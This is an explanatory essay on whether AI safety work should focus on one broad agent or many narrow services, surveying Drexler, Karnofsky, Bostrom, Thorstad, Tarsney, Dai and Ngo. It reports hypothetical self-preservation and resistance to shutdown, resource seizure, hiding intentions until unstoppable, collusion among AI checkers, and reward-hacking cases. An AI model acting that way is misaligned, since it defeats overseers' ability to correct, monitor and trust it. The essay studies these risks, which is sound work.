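# One Broad AI System or Many Narrow Ones: Where Safety Work Should Concentrate

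## What "broad" and "narrow" mean, and where the question came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) could transform the world in two ways. A single AI system might learn to do almost any task that people do with their minds, or many systems might each do a few tasks well and together cover most of what people now do. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems, have argued for more than a decade about which is more likely and how to divide their effort.

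The answer changes what safety researchers work on. If the danger lies in one very capable system, the central problem is misalignment, where a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Researchers would then study what the system aims at, whether it behaves the same way when nobody is checking, and whether people can still correct it or switch it off. If the danger lies among many limited systems, each could do exactly what its owner wanted and they could still cause harm together. Researchers call this multi-agent failure, harm that comes from how systems interact and that nobody can trace to a fault in one of them. Testing each system alone in a laboratory would miss it. The useful work would be closer to financial regulation, with rules for how systems deal with one another, monitoring of whole markets, and liability for owners. Some dangers, such as deliberate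 misuse, arise in both cases, so the choice is rarely all or nothing, but a funder with a fixed budget still has to choose which to prioritize.

### Breadth

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, calls an AI system narrow if its developers trained it for one task or a small set of tasks and would have to retrain it for anything else. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is the usual example. A broad system performs well on most kinds of cognitive task, including tasks nobody specifically built it for. The closest systems today are foundation models, large models that a developer trains once on wide-ranging data and then adapts to many uses. ChatGPT and Claude run on foundation models. European law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for roughly the same thing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an older term for something more ambitious, usually a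 machine that could do any intellectual task a human can.

"Broad" and "narrow" are convenient names for the two ends of a scale, with no sharp line between them. In 2023 Morris and colleagues at DeepMind published "Levels of AGI", which grades how well a system performs (from "emerging" up to "superhuman") separately from how wide its range is. It rates AlphaGo as narrow and "virtuoso", one level below superhuman. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, rates the scheme highly for giving generality a separate axis, but finds the performance levels unfinished because they refer to human percentiles and the conversion from percentile to level still needs work. Morris and colleagues also allowed only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) objected to this in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and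 Governance* and proposed five. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, records the disagreement. Five grades fit existing products better, since a coding assistant that also searches the web and drafts reports is much broader than AlphaGo but much narrower than a system for every task.

A system can know about many subjects and still be useful for only one task. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives the example of a translation system. It would benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, because the texts it translates are about those things, but it would still only translate. Drexler calls such a system an AI service, meaning that it delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. It is narrow by the definition above, because breadth depends on the tasks a system is useful for, regardless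 of what it had to learn to do them.

### Agency, copies and control

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) still gives the clearest account of how an agent differs from other software, using a pair of two-line programs. Both programs begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, based on the available data. The "tool" then summarises the calculation for a person, including the alternatives and their likely consequences, while the "agent" carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores the possible routes and displays the best one, but the user does the driving.

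The distinction between tools and agents does not depend on breadth. Karnofsky wrote of a "tool-AGI" that would give advice on any subject and act on none of it, while a program that trades a single kind of security by itself is a very narrow agent. The distinction assumes that programmers can separate the calculating step from the acting step. Karnofsky stated this assumption and thought it held for most or all modern software.

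Agency can also change while the trained model stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy on a six-step scale borrowed from self-driving cars, from a system that can act only as its principal dictates to one that performs all tasks without oversight. They treat autonomy as separate from generality, and note that one model's profile may vary enormously with the tools its developers attach and the environment they put it in. Their example from finance contrasts an adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes one computer-using model handling the same user request at five levels of autonomy, and concludes that autonomy is a design decision that need not follow from capability.

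A trained model is a very large file of numbers, and its owner can run as many copies as the hardware allows. The copies have the same strengths and faults, so a thousand copies of one model checking one another's work are much weaker protection than a thousand independent reviewers. Copies can also share experience. Drexler's example is self-driving cars, whose developers can pool millions of miles of driving a day and use them to improve the system in every vehicle. Ten thousand of these cars may therefore count as one system for most safety testing.

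Unity of control is the degree to which the running systems serve a single set of goals, whether a person, a company or another program sets them. Such a program may be an orchestrator, which divides a task and assigns the parts to other systems. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* counts other agents among an agent's possible users, so there may be several machines in the chain of instructions between an agent and a human. Unity of control is the hardest of the four properties to observe. A thousand copies may belong to one company but work for a thousand unrelated customers. Copies with different owners may also behave alike simply because they are copies, and so look coordinated when they are not.

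Five familiar cases show how the properties combine.

| System | Breadth | Agency | Copies | Unity of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chess engine playing one game | Narrow | Yes, within the game | One | One user |
| A translation service | Narrow | No | Many | One company |
| A chat model that only answers questions | Broad | Little or none | Many | The developer sets limits; each user directs one conversation |
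| A thousand copies of one coding agent on one project | Broad model, one kind of work | Yes | A thousand | One orchestrator |
| A market of trading programs | Narrow | Yes | Many, of different designs | None |

Several of these entries are judgements. If the chess engine's user switches it to analysis, it lists moves with their scores but plays none of them, which changes its entry under "Agency" and no others. The coding agents would no longer be under unified control if a thousand separate firms used them. But the table is enough to show that some common inferences are wrong. A system can have either breadth or agency without the other, and a large number of systems may or may not be centrally directed.

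The table also has no row for a single broad agent that runs as one copy and pursues one goal. Most of the early literature was about this kind of system, and people who picture it tend to treat the four properties as a single property.

### Transformative AI

Safety researchers also needed a term for how much they thought AI might change the world. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term refers to AI's effects on humanity, whereas "AGI" and "superintelligence" refer to what a system can do (LessWrong, *Transformative AI*).

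Karnofsky chose effects on purpose. He wanted to include AI that lacks many human abilities and changes the world through a few domains. His more detailed definition counts AI as transformative if it meets any one of three descriptions:

- AI systems that could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, where that technology then drives the transition.
- AI systems that could perform, unaided and at a cost similar to human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
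- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology built around AI that itself becomes the main driver of the transition.

A narrow system could meet the third description, and perhaps the first, if the science in question were specialised enough. The second requires a broad range of abilities, either in one system or spread across many. Karnofsky's comment on it describes one AI "with such broad abilities", but ten thousand narrow systems that covered the jobs between them would also meet it. So the definition leaves open whether the cause is broad or narrow AI.

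Some definitions of transformative AI rule out a narrow system as the cause by their wording alone. One of the four collected in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019), from Horowitz in 2018, requires AI that can "go beyond a narrow task". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give a good reason not to adopt this definition. Nuclear weapons transformed war and diplomacy, even though most scholars do not count them as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the steam engine. So a technology with few uses can still produce a change that no motivated group could reverse.

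The same paper fairly criticises the use of "transformative" for very different claims: that AI will irreversibly change one important domain, that it will spread through the economy as electricity did, or that it will alter civilisation as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy meant the last. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition thought it meant something much smaller. He charted six measures of human wellbeing and empowerment over recorded history, and the industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or either world war did. Because the definition is based on effects, nobody can be certain that a system qualifies until those effects have arrived. Karnofsky's three descriptions partly avoid this problem, since an observer could check at least the first two against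 what systems can do.

### How the question arose

The debate took shape in 2012 with a review of the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. As he summarised the institute's view, there was some chance that someone would build an AGI within the next 20 to 100 years, and it would likely have a utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes, whose score the system tries to maximise. The institute thought the system would be too powerful to stop, so the crucial task was to make its utility function match what people want. Karnofsky asked why the AGI had to be an agent at all. He argued that practically all existing software could run as a tool, and that tool-AGI ought to be the default expectation.

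The idea was about a year old by then. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, traces it to a 2011 discussion between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute. Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, conceded before publication that the institute had not answered the point in clear writing, and he and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky posted replies later that year. Gwern's title contains the objection that has lasted best, that tools are likely to turn into agents. Both sides were arguing about agency. People later began using "tool" and "narrow" as synonyms, which has caused a good deal of confusion.

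In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The book made the single powerful agent the standard case for a generation of safety researchers. Drexler, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom, circulated documents questioning that standard case between December 2016 and November 2018, and published them as a report in January 2019. In his model, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), many AI services together cover every task, including building new services. On a slide for a workshop in Puerto Rico that month, he wrote that the "C" in CAIS does the work of the "G" in AGI (Drexler, 2019, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*).

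In his Slate Star Codex *Book Review* of the report, Scott Alexander thought that Drexler had more or less joined two older ideas, the economist Robin Hanson's expectation of many AIs and the argument about tools, and he found the result close to common sense. He also wrote that there was no reason to build a single AI that both translates languages and plays Go. That was a fair description of AI in 2019, but it soon proved wrong as a forecast. OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report, and within a few years developers were training single models that translated, wrote software and answered questions about law.

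Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his conceptual model fitted events quite well, although the technology had moved far from anything he had anticipated. His verdict on his own forecast deserves some discount, but foundation models don't clearly support either side. One model does thousands of kinds of work, as a broad system would, yet companies sell it by the request, as a service that answers and stops, which resembles the world Drexler described.

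Developers then gave these models tools and let them act. AI companies informally named 2025 the "year of the agent", according to Aguirre, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention that the software firm Salesforce aimed to deploy a billion agents by the end of that year. By 2026 companies were running broad models as agents, often in many copies at once.

Current positions differ on which of the four properties is the source of danger. Those who follow Bostrom worry most about a broad agent with the wrong goals. Drexler expects bounded services to supply general capability, and thinks how people choose to use them is the harder problem. Aguirre would let developers build systems with any two of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, but wants governments to prevent systems that combine all three. Other researchers focus on the connections between systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel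 list coordination failures, harmful competition and collusion among the risks that arise when many agents meet, and some writers expect a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that has general capability even though no single agent in it does.

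## Theory: general capability from many bounded services

Drexler's 2019 report is still the fullest argument that many bounded systems could do everything people once expected of a single broad agent. The argument is scattered over 40 chapters and repeats itself, but it is coherent. Drexler starts from how people develop AI now and asks where that process leads, whereas earlier writers had usually started from a finished superintelligent agent and asked how to control it.

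### From automated research to comprehensive services

Drexler's premise is that advances in AI will gradually let machines take over or speed up any human task. People still do parts of AI research, so he concludes that machines will take over or speed up those parts too. He thinks this conclusion is relatively uncontroversial. People disagree much more about what the automated research would look like.

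In 1966 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers mostly pictured a single agent rewriting its own code. Drexler argues that the explosion doesn't require such an agent. AI research consists of many loosely connected jobs, such as writing training algorithms, making benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips, and none of them needs a system that can do everything. By 2017 researchers had programs that tuned the settings of a training run, found improved learning rules and designed parts of neural networks. People still had to decide what range of options these programs would search, and Drexler expected that to continue for some time. But partial automation is enough to start a feedback loop, because it speeds up research, which produces better research tools.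 No program has to modify itself, because one program can help build another, which developers then test and install, much as engineers use this year's chips to design next year's.

Drexler sees little reason to put the whole research process inside one self-improving agent, though somebody could still do it. The agent would need the same research skills as a loose collection of tools, plus a way to combine them and act on its own, so it would be harder to build. It would also come later. A system has to be good at building AI before it can make itself superintelligent, and developers would already be using that system, or a slightly weaker predecessor, to build products.

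Drexler gets from automated research to general capability by defining general intelligence as the open-ended ability to develop new abilities, and he treats that ability as one more service. When a customer asks for something that no existing service can do, some services work out what the customer wants, propose designs and ask for clarification. Others build and test a new system, then monitor and upgrade it once people are using it. The new system joins the stock of services. Services that build services are also built by other such services, a regress he describes as "loopy, not infinite". The stock can therefore grow towards covering every task while each service does only a few.

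In Drexler's account, basic research could run very fast with little human attention because it produces algorithms and components that do not act on the world. Applications need a lot of human guidance, but developers have to provide it anyway to make products that do what users want. This division was clearer in 2019 than it is now. A foundation model comes out of research in nearly the same form that customers later use, so little of its development counts as basic research in Drexler's sense.

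### Wide knowledge in a bounded task

The services that interpret requests and coordinate other services would have to understand a great deal about the world, which seems to reintroduce the broad agent. Drexler answers with the example of a translation system, which takes in one string of text, returns another and stops, however much it knows. He drew on research at the time by Google, which had trained its system on tens of millions of sentence pairs without anyone writing a formal definition of translation. The examples, the scoring and the limits on computing were enough to set the task. One version handled 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, no more than the version for a single pair used. When researchers compared the model's internal representations, sentences with the same meaning lay close together whatever their language. This suggests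 that the system had learned something about meaning in general, even though it only translated.

Drexler thinks pressure to be efficient keeps such a system to its task. Developers reward it for good translations and penalise it for the computing it uses. Abilities outside the task take up memory and time, so the pressure removes them. He wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path.

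As a general rule this has turned out to be wrong, since a foundation model that translates can also plan a route. The prompt, further training and what the developer lets the model connect to still limit its task. These limits are weaker than the lack of an ability, because nobody can misuse an ability that a system lacks, while a determined user may find a way to bring out one that a model has but doesn't normally use. Drexler left open how many tasks resemble translation. He also gave an example of one that doesn't, an autonomous company that applied the same broad knowledge to making as much money as possible, which he said could create enormous risks.

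### Why services might be safe

Part of the safety case depends on separating learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, but they call an expert intelligent for what the expert can already do. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories would still be an expert. Drexler points out that software developers routinely separate learning from competence when they train a system, freeze it and release the frozen version. A frozen system cannot drift after testing, so the tests apply to the system that customers will use. This reasoning holds for the trained model, but an agent that keeps notes and reads them the next day can change its behaviour considerably while the model stays fixed, so developers have to limit memory as well as learning.

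Many safety researchers also assumed that a group of very capable rational agents would in effect behave as one agent. Drexler calls the case for this extraordinarily weak. It usually starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences among gambles are consistent in certain ways, then some utility function u fits them, and the agent always picks the gamble with the highest expected utility, Σ pᵢu(xᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ. Even a program that never acts meets these conditions, as does one that acts only once, since a single choice cannot be inconsistent. The theorem also applies to individual agents, and agents that each maximise something need not maximise anything as a group.

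The prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory, shows why. Two agents each decide whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each scores 3, and if both refuse, each scores 1. If only one cooperates, it scores 0 and the other scores 5. Each agent scores more by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and score 1. A single agent that controlled both choices and valued both scores would not choose 1 and 1 when it could have 3 and 3.

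Drexler wants to use such conflicts. One service can propose a plan while another is rewarded for finding faults in it, and the customer can consult either. He shows that a system of services need not act as one agent, but a particular system still might, and he accepts that agent-like behaviour could emerge by accident.

The claim about bounded goals is a reply to Bostrom, who argued that a wide range of final goals lead to the same intermediate ones: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had noted around 1990 that a machine trying to play the best possible chess might turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler answers with another of Bostrom's theses, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If that is right, a superintelligent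 system could have the goal of translating one sentence, and it would gain nothing from existing longer or controlling more of the world's computers.

To see what this argument requires, suppose a system's score is q − λc, where q is the quality of its answer, c is the amount of computing it uses, and λ is the penalty per unit of computing. Suppose also that it must answer by time T. Acquiring more computing is worthwhile only if it raises q by more than the added penalty and the system can acquire and use it before T. Developers can set λ as high as they like because, as Drexler notes, it need not match the real price of computing. But c may not include computing that the system steals, and a system with a year to work has plenty of time to seek out more computing.

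Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who summarised the report in 2019, accepted the point when fellow researcher Richard Ngo pressed him on it. Shah replied that a service would seize resources if it could do so and use them productively within its time limit, and the hope is that no such opportunity exists. That hope is reasonable when the service is translating a sentence, but much weaker when it is running a company for a year.

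The last main safety claim is that a customer who cannot trust one very capable system might ask several and have them check one another's answers. A common objection is that the systems would collude to deceive the customer. Drexler thinks collusion is fragile, and describes the conditions that help and hinder it.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Few systems take part | Many systems take part |
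| It can succeed with some systems left out | A single defector can expose it |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | Their histories differ and some have opposed aims |
| They meet repeatedly and can see one another's actions | Each decision happens once and most actions are hidden |
| They all know that these conditions hold | Each lacks important facts about the situation |

Good engineering tends to produce the conditions in the right-hand column anyway, because developers who want better answers will use several proposers and critics, and don't need to give any of them a memory of earlier cases. How much this protects against deception depends heavily on how similar the systems are. Suppose each critic has a 30% chance of spotting a deceptive answer. If ten critics are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If they are copies of one model and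 fail on the same answers, the chance stays at 70%. When most services run on a handful of foundation models, developers have to create diversity deliberately.

### Risks and research priorities

Drexler never claimed that a world of services would be safe. He gives his own list of dangers:

- Services that build AI could make it easier to build the dangerous self-modifying agents that his model otherwise makes unnecessary.
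- People who want to do harm could use services to do it.
- Services could disrupt employment, business, privacy or military security without anyone intending harm.
- Services could please the people they harm, as addictive games and messages designed to appeal regardless of truth already do.
- Several services working together could start to behave like an agent with goals that nobody chose.

He thinks agents built to make money without limit would be especially hard to deal with. In one of his examples, somebody gives a learning system internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. The system could bet against a company's shares, then lower their price by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. It could buy much of the help it needed from other AI services, each doing an ordinary job.

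Some of the research Drexler recommends follows directly from the list. He wants ways to detect people who misuse AI, security services that could contain a dangerous agent, and studies of when a combination of harmless components begins to act like an agent. He also wants researchers to write down the good practices developers already follow, which would take little effort and get them used to working on guidelines together. The general principle is differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

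The project he returns to most often is a model that predicts what people would approve of. Researchers could train it on news, fiction, court records, law and moral philosophy, and invite the public to find cases it gets wrong. Other systems could then check their plans with it before acting, and drop any that it predicts people would find unacceptable. Its weakness is that it would assess only the consequences another system had already predicted, so it would miss any harmful side effect that nobody foresaw.

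More surprisingly, Drexler suggests shifting AI research in general towards automating AI research. This would speed up all research, including dangerous work, so it is good advice only if automated research remains open to inspection, as he expects. He would also keep the existing work on single agents, to find out which kinds are safe for which tasks and at what point they become dangerous. He therefore proposed broadening the field. Shah estimated in 2019 that one person was working on Drexler's model, while somewhere between tens and hundreds were working on single agents.

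### Which services arrive first

A plan of this kind works only if the protective services arrive in time. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, argued soon after the report came out that they probably would not. Many services that reduce risk seem to need general, high-level reasoning, especially those that would help with human failings, while many that increase risk need only solve technical problems. If narrow abilities are easier to build, the dangerous services will arrive first. For example, a program that searches for ways to break into computers needs a narrow skill and a clear measure of success, while a service that helps rival governments agree on limits has to understand politics, law and what each side would accept.

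Dai concluded that a world of services would be quite unsafe and hard to make safe. He thought a single AGI would be highly unsafe by default, but that research might make it safe. He therefore opposed any push towards services until people understood the order of arrival better, and he doubted that anyone could predict it with much confidence until very late. Ngo had ended his commentary on the report by suggesting that researchers try to make Drexler's world more likely, but he agreed with Dai that he had not thought this through and withdrew the suggestion.

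Shah was somewhat more hopeful. He thought that, given enough time, people could use services to build global systems that control any later agents, as governments control most people. When Ngo asked how likely this was, Shah guessed about 5% and said he had made the number up. Such control would require good international coordination as well as good services, so his reply concedes much of Dai's case.

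A better reply is that some protective services are narrow too. Drexler describes a monitor that watches which other services a system calls on. A system that organises food production would normally call on services for preparing and delivering food, and the monitor would raise a warning if it began calling on services for making nerve poisons. The monitor would not need to understand politics or settle moral questions. Software testing and intrusion detection are similarly narrow. Dai's generalisation is still plausible for the hardest problems, but not for the whole list.

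He assumed that general reasoning would come late, but language models brought a good deal of it early, along with a usable sense of what people approve of. However, the same models can also help with the technical work that worried him. His objection now depends less on which abilities are harder to build and more on whether defenders use them as quickly as attackers do.

### Whether "service" is too vague

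Dai also complained that the word "service" covers too much. It includes image classifiers, people's AI advisers, strategic planners and AI researchers, and the later examples begin to resemble AGI. He thought AGI, understood as something close to an expected utility maximiser, was a clearer idea. Shah answered that this definition, taken literally, excludes nothing, because any behaviour fits some utility function. One could say that a calculator prefers correct sums, but nobody would learn anything from that. He still conceded that AGI was the slightly clearer term.

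Drexler's requirement of bounded results, resources and time does not help much without numbers, since a system with ten years and a trillion dollars is also bounded. The dispute between Shah and Ngo over who would run companies shows the difficulty. Shah imagined human chief executives who stay in charge while AI advisers do most of the work, as a driver follows Google Maps but checks that the road is not closed. Ngo replied that the AI would then be the chief executive and the human the board of directors. They were describing the same arrangement, and calling the adviser a service does not settle which description is right. Drexler accepts that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents.

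Some of Drexler's predictions can be tested without settling what the word means. He thought it implausible that training one undifferentiated system would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving, and expected developers to build broad capability by joining specialised parts. For work with language, that prediction has largely failed. He also wrote that broad superintelligent services "will (or readily could)" come before superintelligent agents. The words in brackets make this claim almost impossible to refute, because even if the agents came first, it might still be true that the services readily could have.

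The evidence is mixed on Drexler's claim that people would have little practical reason to build general agents. Companies now run broad models as agents, which counts against it, but he meant an agent that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals, and most customers still pay for bounded work. Ngo's main objection is that services powerful enough to compete with a unified agent would be hard to make safe individually. That objection would still apply if Drexler were right about what customers want.

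The vagueness matters much less when people treat the model as design advice. A developer can give a system a shorter deadline, less memory or fewer permissions without first deciding whether it is a service, and can test whether the change made it safer. Drexler says his model both describes how AI develops and recommends how it should, and the advice could be good even where the description has failed.

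### What Drexler kept and changed in 2023

In 2023 Drexler reassessed most of the report chapter by chapter. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single general technology was providing many of them instead. He concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier, since a developer can fit a broad model to a narrow role with some further training or a well-chosen prompt. This keeps the service model but drops the idea that its components would be narrow internally. He also admitted that language models had significantly weakened, but not defeated, his argument that a single general system would be needlessly complicated.

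Drexler had already written in 2019 that somebody would probably build AGI unless others actively prevented it, so his 2023 statement that the development of general agents seemed likely was less of a change than it appears. He did revise his estimate of the difficulty, because language models suggested a more direct route to general agents than he had expected. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be more valuable, or safer, than an equally capable arrangement of task-focused ones.

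Some of his safety claims held up better than others. Language models strengthened his distinction between learning and competence, since they learn an enormous amount from text without acting on anything. He kept his claim about collusion, arguing that developers can make copies of a model differ through training and prompts, and can leave out communication and lasting memory. He also thought his approval models had in effect arrived, because a language model can already flag another system's plan as one people would object to.

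Drexler was more worried about the arguments from rationality and bounded goals, which concern what a system has reason to do. But a language model can imitate many characters, and one that plays a power-seeking machine may act like one whether or not it has reason to. He called this update "far from reassuring". He also qualified his faith in efficiency. Cheaper and better models attract more users, so more copies run and their total effect on the world grows. Competition among models could also favour agent-like behaviour over time.

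Drexler took the importance of research on single agents for granted and presented the services model as an addition to it. He was no less concerned about the dangers he had listed in 2019, which language models had made more concrete and more urgent. But he expected the main threat to come from people acting irresponsibly, maliciously or in pursuit of power.

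## Theory: why one broad system might win, and what breadth costs

Drexler expected bounded services to supply everything people might want from a single broad agent. Several critics thought somebody would build the agent anyway, because it would work better or cost less. How much that matters depends on an older argument, mainly Bostrom's, that a very capable agent would be dangerous with almost any open-ended goal.

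### Goals, resources and shutdown

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended the two theses that came up in Drexler's reply to him. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence does not determine final goals. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a superintelligent system could have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on one island or calculating the digits of pi. He thought goals like these would be easier to build into a system than human values. The thesis concerns which minds are possible and leaves open which ones developers will produce.

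In the second, the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom expected many intelligent agents to pursue the same intermediate goals because these help with so many final goals. The agent that calculates pi would produce no more digits if somebody switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival. Likewise, it has a reason to stop its programmers from giving it a different goal. More computers would mean more digits, so it also has a reason to acquire them. It might even have a reason to eliminate people, since they could get in the way and are made of usable matter. It might cooperate with people for years and then stop once it expected to calculate more digits without them.

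A program that can copy itself loses little when someone deletes one copy, provided the other copies keep the same goal. Bostrom therefore thought a software agent would have more reason to keep its goal unchanged than to keep any particular copy running.

Drexler replied that a system with a small enough goal would gain nothing from extra resources. Bostrom had already considered an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it can always use spare resources to check again. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of error is 1% after the first count and each further check halves it. After k checks the chance of success is 1 − 0.01/2ᵏ, which rises with every check. An agent that faces no charge for checking never stops. If each check carries a charge equivalent to a 0.001 chance of success, the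 agent stops after three, because the fourth would add only about 0.0006. The small goal therefore limits the agent's use of resources only when combined with the charge. As with Drexler's bounded services, the agent could avoid the charge by stealing computing.

### What breadth adds

A reason to seek power is harmless in a system that has no means of getting it. A chess engine cannot resist being switched off, because all it can do is move chess pieces. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed six abilities that would help a system take control of the world, and *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them:

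- improving its own intelligence
- planning for distant goals and overcoming opposition
- manipulating people
- breaking into computers
- developing new technology
- earning money

Each ability deals with a different obstacle. A system that can hack but not plan might steal money without knowing how to use it, and one that can plan but not persuade might never get anyone to build what it needs. In Bostrom's scenario, a system gradually takes over the work of improving itself and acquires whatever abilities it lacks. It then behaves well while it prepares, and acts openly only when nobody can stop it. Breadth seems so important because a serious gap in the system's abilities could ruin the plan at any stage.

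Bostrom himself weakened the link between breadth and winning. He thought a system strong only at AI research might be able to build the other abilities, and that great strength in a few narrow areas could eventually be enough for a patient system with no opponents. The lack of opponents is a very large assumption. He also counted an ability as one of the six only if it substantially exceeded the combined capability of the rest of civilisation. That standard is much harder to meet if civilisation already has thousands of strong AI services, as in Drexler's model.

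The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to inferring power from intelligence. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity let humans dominate other animals. Davis answered that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse, rather than as a person is to a mouse. This is a good objection to reasoning from brain size, but it has less force against the list of six abilities, because researchers can test hacking or persuasion directly without settling how intelligence in general relates to power.

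### How far the danger argument reaches

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks Bostrom's definition joins two claims that need separate arguments: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, and that they would pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for danger needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

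Thorstad accepts that developers will build agents whose goals are slightly wrong. An agent that put a little too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. A catastrophe requires an agent that places almost no value on people keeping control, or has another goal strong enough to outweigh that value. He argues that known training failures are far less severe than this. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for having few dry tomatoes in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. These were simple systems, and Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems train on a wider range of situations.

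If he is right about that, breadth makes a system safer in at least one respect. A language model can explain what keys are for, which a narrow agent that collects them cannot do. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model that gives the right answer in conversation may act differently after developers have trained it to get results. But Thorstad's distinction between seeking some power and seeking all of it is sound. Defenders of Bostrom's argument need to explain why an agent's other values would not restrain it.

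Other philosophers have tried to find out how much follows from rationality alone. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considered agents whose basic desires are selected at random. He found that rationality biases them towards choices that leave less to chance, and towards keeping their desires, which Bostrom had also predicted. According to Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Gallow did not find a general tendency to seek power. Tarsney himself was somewhat more favourable to the idea that there is one.

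Tarsney imagines an agent moving through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities are assigned at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. One position in the tree gives more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities over the outcomes. If the agent can achieve everything from position A that it could from position B, then A is at least as good as B, whatever its utilities are. In this sense, power is useful for almost any goal.

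However, often neither range contains the other. Tarsney gives a general example, and here is a version with four outcomes. Suppose the agent can choose between a veto and a boost. The veto rules out any one outcome and gives each of the others a 1/3 chance. The boost raises any one outcome to a 1/2 chance and gives each of the others a 1/6 chance.

| Agent | Expected utility of the veto | Expected utility of the boost |
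|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one outcome (utility 0) and likes the rest (utility 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes one outcome (utility 1) and dislikes the rest (utility 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please takes the veto, while the one that is hard to please takes the boost. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict both choices without further information about the agent's goals.

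Near-absolute power is an exception, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would do better than in almost any other position, whatever it wanted. Tarsney concludes that the convergence thesis is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining that kind of power. It is relatively uninformative about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for such power and seeking power carries large risks. Bostrom made a similar qualification in 2012, writing that agents competing with others of similar strength might not find more resources worth acquiring, and that nobody yet understood the strategic considerations well.

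The danger of a broad agent therefore depends partly on how far ahead of its rivals it gets. A system with a large lead would be in almost exactly the situation Bostrom described, but among many equals it would have much weaker reasons to seek control. Still, Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. He does not claim that real agents will have random goals. Developers choose how agents are trained, and they might produce agents that are averse to power or that use it well.

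### Ngo's dilemma

Ngo agreed with much of Drexler's forecast, and expected AI services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argued that designers face a dilemma, because more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

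His main reason was that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. To write the essay, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. It came from conversations and reading, drew on broad background knowledge, and changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold that understanding and pass it to another that wrote essays.

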